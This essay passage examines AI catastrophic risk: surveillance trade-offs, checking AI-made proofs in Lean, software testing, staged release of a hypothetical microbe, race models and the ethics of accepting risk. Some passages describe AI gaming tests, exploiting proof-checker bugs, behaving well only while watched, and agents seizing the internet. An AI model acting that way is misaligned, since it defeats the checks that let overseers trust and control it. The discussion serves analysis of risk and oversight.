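The system would also accuse many innocent people. If one person in a million worldwide was planning mass murder, and the AI classified 99.9% of people correctly, it would flag almost all of the 8,000 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. Human officers would then have to investigate about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter.

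Surveillance could also be more dangerous than the threat it is meant to prevent. Amodei warns that the same AI that looked for plotters could list everyone who disagreed with the government. Suppose that surveillance reduced the yearly risk of devastation from 0.5% to 0.1%, but carried a 1% yearly risk of permanent tyranny. People who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject it. If the risk of devastation without surveillance were 5%, they might accept it. Nobody knows either risk, which is a reason to be wary of building a surveillance system that would be so hard to dismantle.

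Bostrom suggests that people might start with narrower measures. Governments could track dangerous materials, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and let a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of allowing anyone to buy a machine that makes it. Most people would remain unwatched, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support some of these measures. But such measures protect only against dangers already recognised.

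## Whether people can check what they could not have invented

People can recognise a dangerous invention only if they can check it, and an AGI might produce inventions that no person could have made. The five positions disagree about how much people could learn about such an invention before using it.

Whether people can check an invention depends on what kind it is. Machines can use proofs to check some inventions, such as theorems and small computer programs. People can safely test others before use, as they do with most software and most machines. But some, like the nitrogen-fixing microbe, have important effects that appear only after release.

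What people control depends on how they can check the invention. If the AI can supply a proof, people choose what it should prove and confirm that it proved exactly that. If they rely on tests, they choose the tests, decide how much risk to accept, and keep the ability to withdraw the product. If the effects appear only after release, they control how much to release, where, and for how long, as long as they can still stop the release.

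One invention may need all of these checks. A new encryption program might come with a proof that its arithmetic is right. Its makers would still have to test how fast it ran on old phones, and nobody could predict how criminals would use it.

### How a computer checks a proof

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where in the autumn of 2026 AI systems produced proofs too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians check such proofs with Lean, a programming language. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

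A person or an AI writes the statement and the proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, results already proved, or a few basic axioms. A simplified proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows how this works. S(n) means the number after n, so 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3). Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m).

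1. Since 2 is S(1), the second rule gives 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1).
2. Since 1 is S(0), the same rule gives 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0).
3. The first rule gives 2 + 0 = 2, so 2 + 1 = S(2) = 3.
4. Therefore 2 + 2 = S(3) = 4.

The kernel only has to match each step of a proof to a rule, so it doesn't matter who found the proof or how. The kernel might have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

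The kernel cannot check whether the definitions match what people meant. If someone redefined addition so that every sum was 4, it would accept both 2 + 2 = 4 and 7 + 9 = 4. It would also accept any conclusion about whole numbers that are both even and odd, because no such numbers exist.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that one team asked an automated system to translate the disproof into Lean. Lean's library lacked some of the number theory the system needed, so it filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team finished a translation only by assuming the two deepest results without proving them. In June, a researcher at OpenAI used a newer model to produce a version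 that assumed nothing beyond the usual axioms.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to guard against such problems in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions he would ask about Lean code written by an AI:

- Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
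- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors?
- Does the code prove that statement and not an altered one?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but someone who knows what mathematicians meant by the statement has to answer the question about it.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by a model that it had not made public. According to Xena, around 45% came with some Lean code. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

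*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted problems instead of papers. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372 (9%). It said 63% of the 372 were fully solved, and 42% had a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Besides the three withdrawals, 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics.

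They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Checking by hand would cost far more. If an expert needed a month to check each paper, 722 papers would take 60 years. If the proofs were all in Lean and an expert needed an hour to check each statement, the same job would take 722 hours, or about 18 working weeks. This saving is the best reason to think people could keep up with a much faster inventor, at least in mathematics.

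Checking a proof in Lean depends on the code proving what the paper claims. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more, but a reader who assumed that it always proved the main theorem would have been wrong in more than one case in eight.

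### Disputes about what was proved

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down and carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. OpenAI published a written proof and a proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two proofs do not correspond.

The theorem is probably still true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who read the paper to learn why the Lean proof works would have learned a different argument. An AGI could make the same mistake with the microbe by giving the company a valid proof that it dies in winter and giving the biologists an explanation that describes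 some other mechanism. The biologists would then think they understood the microbe, and might change the gene that its death depended on.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation into Lean, and that the task is harder than the halting problem. Like the proof that no procedure can detect every harmful program, their argument rules out only a method that works for every text. Experts could still read a particular statement and agree on what it means.

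In October, OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists compared the Lean code, about a million lines long, with the problem it was supposed to solve. On November 10 they said they were satisfied that OpenAI's model had proved the first part of the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

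Peter Woit, in the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, calls OpenAI's claim extremely misleading. The official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless other techniques establish further properties, and he says OpenAI produced exactly this kind. He does not allege a mistake in the million lines of code. A proof-checking kernel cannot settle the dispute, which is about what the code proves and whether that meets the requirements for the prize.

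### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on one particular line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have tried to prove his conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, ever since.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. He also claimed to have proved a generalised version, which covers a wider family of functions. He published the proof as Lean code, without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the code as 17 million lines with no comments, in 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large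 parts of the argument.

People could easily check the statement, because it is short and they had written it themselves. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported adding it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year earlier. The statement is roughly that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can check this statement, and the definition of the zeta function behind it, without reading any of the proof.

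A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem's statement matched Mathlib's exactly, and several checkers accepted the proof. The checkers ran on the export, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not execute. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one checker took about 28 minutes. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years.

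According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models had become very good at finding bugs and found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that summer that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner says he has not seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. In response to the worry, he built a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof. That checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

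The announcements came slightly before the checks were complete. The joint statement of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers of the exported proof, but Maier reports that the kernel had accepted every file separately and had not finished its run on the full export by the next morning. Later work makes this gap much less important. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein finished checking the shortest version the next day, and the tools found no errors. The article also says Alpöge was joking when he said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long, a figure that many news reports repeated.

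The evidence for the theorem is now very strong, and in one respect better than the evidence for most long human proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models, Torres reports.

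So people can sometimes check, within days, what they could not have invented. This counts against any general claim that a weaker mind cannot verify the work of a stronger one. But experts had agreed on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the AI began, and no such statement exists of what it means for a microbe to be safe.

### Checking, understanding and knowing the consequences

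Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". People can check that an invention works without understanding why it works, and even if they understand why, they may not know everything it will do.

Even without AI, mathematicians had already shown that people can check a proof they don't fully understand. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean, made minor corrections and simplified it without fully understanding it.

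People may come to understand a proof some time after it appears. In October, OpenAI published a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed its argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help write an account of the ideas in Alpöge's proof. The account runs to 265 pages and is still incomplete. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that, as of December 2026, no journal had published a complete account that people could read and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

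Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product an AI can supply, from understanding, which is a capacity people keep only if universities go on training them. He wants AI systems that do important reasoning to produce their key claims in a form that machines can check. But he warns that a valid proof may rest on false premises or address a badly specified question, so someone has to understand the subject well enough to notice such errors.

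Lack of understanding does little direct harm with a theorem, but it matters more with inventions that people use in changing conditions. Suppose the microbe passes every test in soil between 5 and 25 degrees, and then a heatwave warms the soil to 32. Biologists who understand the microbe can predict whether it will still die in winter, but those who have only the test results have to run more tests while the microbe is already in the hot soil.

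People can understand an idea completely and still not foresee all its consequences, since some depend on what others do with it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas could do new things with them, some of them practical. Checking a theorem perfectly doesn't show whether somebody will later use it to break a code or design a weapon.

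### What passing tests establishes

Most inventions can't be reduced to a short, exact statement that a machine could prove, so people test them. Software is well suited to testing, because tests are cheap and a failed test usually harms nobody.

AI agents recently ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system. The port involved 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Reading everything would have meant getting through nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 1.7 lines per second for eight hours, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automated checks. In such a project, people exercise control mainly by choosing the goal and the checks, and by deciding when the result is good enough to use.

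A port is also unusually easy to test, because engineers can give the old and new programs the same input and check that the results match. A truly new invention has no older version to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what the right result should be.

Tests usually can't cover every possible input. A file of only eight bytes can have about 18 billion billion different contents, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years to try them all, so testers take a sample. If the true failure rate is three in a million, a million independent tests will all pass only about 5% of the time. A million passes are therefore good evidence that the rate is below three in a million. But a program that people run a billion times a day could still fail nearly 3,000 times a day.

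This calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. An attacker will look for an input that causes a failure, however rare. People mostly write tests for the mistakes people make, and an AI may make others. An AI that can see the tests may also write code that passes them without doing the job, much as Anthropic's research agents exploited statistical shortcuts to predict the right answers. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret.

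After releasing code, a team can count how many changes it later removes. A low count is encouraging, but it reflects only the faults that somebody noticed. If the team accepts code faster than it can read it, the count might stay low because nobody is looking for faults.

Proof can fill some of these gaps. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, into Lean. The new code passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. In a later talk, de Moura states the theorem that if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the same data back.

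That theorem is useful but narrow. It doesn't guarantee that the program runs quickly, that other programs can read the result, or even that the files get smaller. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. People would quickly notice files that did not shrink, but they might not notice that a safety property was missing from something less familiar, such as a microbe.

People can accept less certainty before making a decision if they can reverse it later. If tests miss a fault in ordinary software, its makers can usually restore the old version, and patients in a trial of the AI-designed drug rentosertib could stop taking it. But the software's makers cannot reverse their decision if the program has already spread copies of itself, leaked private data or destroyed the records they would need.

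### Effects that appear only after release

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show how an invention can pass sensible tests and still do great harm. Engineers introduced them around 1930 because, unlike the refrigerator gases then in use, they did not poison people or catch fire. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were drifting high into the atmosphere, where they could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed two years later to cut CFC production, but the ozone layer is still recovering because the chemicals last for decades.

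The original tests were right about fire and poison, but no test on a single refrigerator could have found the damage to the ozone layer, which depended on the total amount released over many years. A proof would not have helped either, since nobody would have thought to include ozone in the statement to be proved. Software can also cause harm that appears only with wide use. A trading program might make money safely for one firm but crash the market if every firm used it.

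Governments could still act in time because CFCs do not multiply. When factories stopped making them, the amount in the air slowly began to fall. The nitrogen-fixing microbe would keep spreading even after its maker stopped producing it.

One response is to release an invention in stages and look for harm before each expansion. Suppose the microbe has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of visibly damaging a stream near any given field. A trial in 10 fields for two years has only a 2% chance of finding any damage. If it finds none, a trial in 1,000 fields for another two years has an 86% chance of finding some. Few streams would be damaged before the company learned of the problem.

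Stages are much less effective at catching slow effects, such as damage to forests that takes 20 years to appear. The company would have to make a stage last that long, or find an early sign that reliably predicts the damage. Biologists who understood how the microbe affects forest soil might know what sign to look for.

The company also has to be able to stop between stages. A built-in limit, such as dying after one season or needing a nutrient that only farmers supply, would make that possible. Nobody can know in advance what the microbe will do to a forest over 20 years, but such a limit would let a laboratory answer part of that question by testing whether the microbe dies in winter.

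The limit has to be extremely reliable, because microbes are so numerous and the ones that escape it survive and multiply. Suppose one field contains a million billion microbes and the limit fails in one in a billion. Then a million will escape. If each microbe has two independent limits that each fail at this rate, both will fail in one microbe in a billion billion, or about one for every thousand fields. Across a million fields, about 1,000 microbes will still escape. The limits may also not be independent, since a single mutation might disable both.

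Farmers would have to buy a limited microbe every year, so the company's customers or rivals would have a reason to remove the limit, and an obedient AGI might show them how.

### What would change people's minds

The Riemann proof shows that the output of a very capable system can be checked by much simpler means. Yudkowsky sees the proof mainly as a warning about capability. In a post quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he says that people had named this result in advance as the obvious sign of dangerously advanced AI. Both readings can be right, because a system can become easier to check in mathematics while it becomes more dangerous elsewhere. The article adds that skill at mathematics might not carry over to less abstract fields.

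If an AI, without being asked, defeated a check that experts had thought sound, that would support his prediction that people would lose control. For example, it might exploit an unknown bug in a proof checker, or write a program that behaved well until it detected that testing had ended. The support would be stronger if more capable systems did this more often and people took longer to discover it each time.

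Supporters of using trusted AI to check inventions could cite AI reviewers that found faults people had missed, as happened with Masullo's draft. The best evidence would come from outside mathematics. Researchers could apply the hidden-error test suggested by Bowkis and colleagues to designs for drugs, chips or microbes, and see whether AI reviewers also found real flaws the researchers had not known about. If different companies' reviewers all missed the same flaws, that would count against the plan.

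The case for AI that only proposes inventions would be stronger if such systems made discoveries as good as those of agents, and if the people in charge sometimes rejected a design for reasons that later proved correct. Alpöge's proof gives this position some support, because strangers could check the finished proof without trusting the system that made it. But by his own account, Claude did much of the work that he could not follow, so he was not simply choosing among proposals he understood.

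Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions would gain support if regulators caught harm from AI-designed products early and withdrew them before it spread, and lose support if unread designs piled up. Mathematicians checked the Riemann proof in a day partly because the problem was the most famous in their field and dozens of volunteers dropped other work for it. The less famous papers in OpenAI's release are a better test, and in mid-November Xena reported that nobody had yet systematically checked many of them.

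Some people fear that humans could destroy themselves even with an obedient AGI. They would be proved right if an invention passed every honest check and then did widespread damage, either because it had an effect that nobody had thought to test or because its owners had asked for the safety limits to be removed.

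## Why people would build something they think might kill them

Some of the people who most fear superintelligence have helped to build the systems that might lead to it. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In a related post, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei said large groups of AI agents might be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

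Greed and recklessness may explain part of this. But careful, well-informed developers who want to stay alive could still contribute to their own destruction, and the simplest reason is that they are competing.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
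2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3, and the world then faces a 70% chance of disaster.

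A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain from the cut is s × e × ε/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team bears the loss only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

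Extra teams raise the danger because each team is less likely to win, so it worries less about what would happen if it won with poor precautions. Enmity raises the danger because it makes losing worse. The danger falls as μ rises, since a large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Information can also raise the danger, which is less obvious. A team that learns it is weak knows that it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, a strong team that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

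| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can make the race slightly safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With the importance of skill (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

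These percentages come from the assumptions and do not measure any real company. The model leaves out everyone except the racers, including regulators. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, whereas some safety work makes a product better and easier to sell. Its most useful result is that each team can choose sensibly, given what the others are doing, and still face a risk that all of them would have made sacrifices to avoid.

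AI companies publish their models' test scores, so they are close to the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another, and trust would lower their enmity, so keeping the scores secret is less helpful than the race model might seem to imply. Secrecy would also keep the scores from outsiders who might restrain the race. Merging teams or agreeing on common aims looks more promising, because these steps directly reduce the number of teams and the enmity between them.

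### One developer in five

Developers who aren't rivals can still cause a disaster if each is free to act alone. Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous system. All five want only what is good for humanity, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it.

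This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares it with the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay. In both cases, the group's average opinion may be quite accurate but doesn't determine the outcome.

One historical example is the Australian landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A company would make the same kind of mistake if it alone thought a self-spreading microbe was safe and released it.

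If the five developers followed a majority vote, a wrongful release would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of one would fall from 41% to under 1%. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce it to 10%. Both reductions depend on the developers making independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty test, voting would make no difference, but the curse would also disappear, because five developers would be no more likely than one to cause a wrongful release.

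Developers who cannot communicate could still allow for the curse. Someone who finds that she alone wants to go ahead should treat the probable disagreement of four other competent people as evidence against going ahead. In one case from Bostrom and colleagues, where errors have a typical size of 1, a developer with one peer should act only if she estimates the benefit at 0.54 or more, and a developer with three peers only if she estimates it at 1 or more. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse does not afflict every group of agents. That is right about ideally rational developers, but it is less reassuring about a company whose staff believe they understand the danger better than their rivals do.

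*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have done much more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his peers would presumably have voted against it. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A society that can survive its mistakes, as Australia survived the introduction of rabbits, may well gain from letting mavericks try things. The argument does not carry over to a system that could kill everyone, because one failure would outweigh any number of earlier successes.

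### Risking other people's lives

A vote among the five developers would still leave out everybody else. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of three agents favour a project while almost all the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They say it might be morally better to count everyone's votes. They also note that people may have declined to develop the ability to build a technology because they thought it dangerous, so a poll of those who can build it would leave many of them out.

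The people who build a dangerous AI could collect a large share of the profits while bearing a tiny share of the expected deaths. Suppose a company's 1,000 employees each expect to become very rich if their AI works, and believe it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, of which 100, or one in eight million, are employees.

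Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Governments usually deal with externalities by taxing them or letting the victims sue, but neither works well here. A company can lose no more than it owns, so its shareholders lose no more in a disaster that costs a thousand times the company's value than in one that just bankrupts it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit or hear it. Aguirre's proposal to make developers strictly liable would deter smaller accidents, but it could not make a company pay for all the damage from the largest one.

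Externalities only partly explain why people would build AGI, because the employees building it would die too. A factory owner who pollutes a river can live upstream, but an AI developer could not move out of a superintelligence's reach. Outsiders might also benefit, since a successful AGI might cure their diseases. But some will gain nothing, because they will die of old age before the cures arrive or live in countries that could not afford them. Future generations would never exist if AGI killed everyone, and nobody can ask them about the risk.

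### The belief that someone worse will build it

A developer who accepts all this may still think that staying out would make things worse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that whoever is ahead then pulls too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The leader could then use AI-designed weapons to disarm every rival with little harm to itself. The paper quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Amodei has argued that companies in democracies need better models than China's if democracies are to prevail.

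If this is true, a cautious developer that drops out leaves the future to a less cautious one. But Amadori and colleagues observe that the doctrine holds only if the winner can control what it has built. People who expect to lose control of a superintelligence have no reason to want their own side to build it first, because it would make little difference who did.

Even a developer that could keep control might be wrong to join the race. Suppose a careful company thinks its rival's AI would have a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and its own a 20% chance. If it stays out, the risk is 40%. If it enters and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 30%. But if its entry makes both companies hurry, and that adds 10 percentage points to each figure, the risk returns to 40%, and the careful company might now be the one that causes the disaster. If hurrying adds more than 10 points, the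 risk is higher than if the company had stayed out.

Each company also judges for itself how careful it is. If five companies all enter because each believes it is the safest, at least four of them are wrong.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, made this kind of decision in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium atoms could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His decision to confide in colleagues was not foolish, because he could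 not see what the Germans were doing, and wrongly dismissing a German bomb seemed far worse than wrongly fearing one.

But everyone in a race can reason this way, and each person who acts on it gives the others more reason to do the same. The argument is much better when outsiders can find out what the supposed rival is doing.

### The case for accepting some risk

Some economists and philosophers think that even a well-informed humanity, acting as one, might choose to take a considerable risk to build AI. If so, people might build dangerous AI even without the faulty incentives or judgement described so far.

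The economist Charles Jones formalizes this reasoning in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his example, AI makes each person's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. Jones values a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year, so a 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as a permanent 6% cut in consumption. A year of growth adds 10%, which makes the gamble worth taking.

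As people become richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then costs exactly what the growth is worth. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value:

- If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would become about 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction along the way.
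- If wellbeing instead rises towards a ceiling, at a rate that economists often assume, they should stop after about four and a half years. They would be 57% richer and would have run a risk of about 4%.

A small change in the risk can reverse the decision. A yearly risk of 2% is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which outweighs the benefit of the growth, so people should never start. The threshold is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7% a year, under both assumptions about wellbeing.

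Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because they are then risking years of life to gain more years, and extra years lose their value more slowly than extra money. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year and values each future year 1% less than the year before. Halving her death rate makes the rest of her life a third more valuable. She should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% in exchange, even if she gets no richer.

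Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) centres its argument on longer life. He compares building a superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Everyone now alive will otherwise die eventually, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if a superintelligence kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Building it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing them was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

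Waiting may still be better than building it at once, because the delay may make it safer. But about 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year, and those who die during a delay would miss the benefits. If the risk of disaster is 20% now, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. Safety research might easily do that in its first years, when researchers have the system to study, and then make slower progress. Under many assumptions, Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

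This conclusion rests on a moral choice, because Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive today. If the future could hold 1,000 times as many people as the present, someone who also counts those future people would find a year's delay worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The calculation should not persuade a reader who thinks extinction is terrible mainly because it would end human history.

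Jones's result depends instead on a judgement about how much good extra wealth does. If wellbeing has no ceiling, enough wealth can justify almost any risk. With the ceiling used above, even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

Both also treat humanity as one patient, although people have different amounts to lose. Suppose that a successful AI would give every survivor 100 more years to live. A 70-year-old who expects another 15 years would gain from any risk of death below 85%, whereas a child who expects another 75 years would gain only if the risk were below 25%. At a risk of 50%, the older person should want the AI built and the child should not, but it would affect them both. Surgery also requires the patient's consent, and a company does not get permission to decide for everyone by arguing that the average person would gain.

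### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have faced a decision like this before. In 1942, a small group of physicists in Berkeley was discussing how to build an atomic bomb when Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they collide hard enough. If the heat from a bomb made some of them fuse, and the energy released made others fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head Los Alamos, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, described the episode in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

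Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this. At Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski and others repeated the calculation in more detail. The main question was whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it through escaping radiation. A 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that the losses always exceeded the gains, whatever the temperature. Where the scientists were unsure of a number, they used the more dangerous value.

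The report, which came a year after the first test, also called the shrinking margin of safety at high temperatures disquieting. It concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure from the same article as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that there had never been any probability of ignition because it was impossible. According to Bethe, Compton was still afraid of it because he had seen neither Bethe's calculation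 nor Konopinski's better one.

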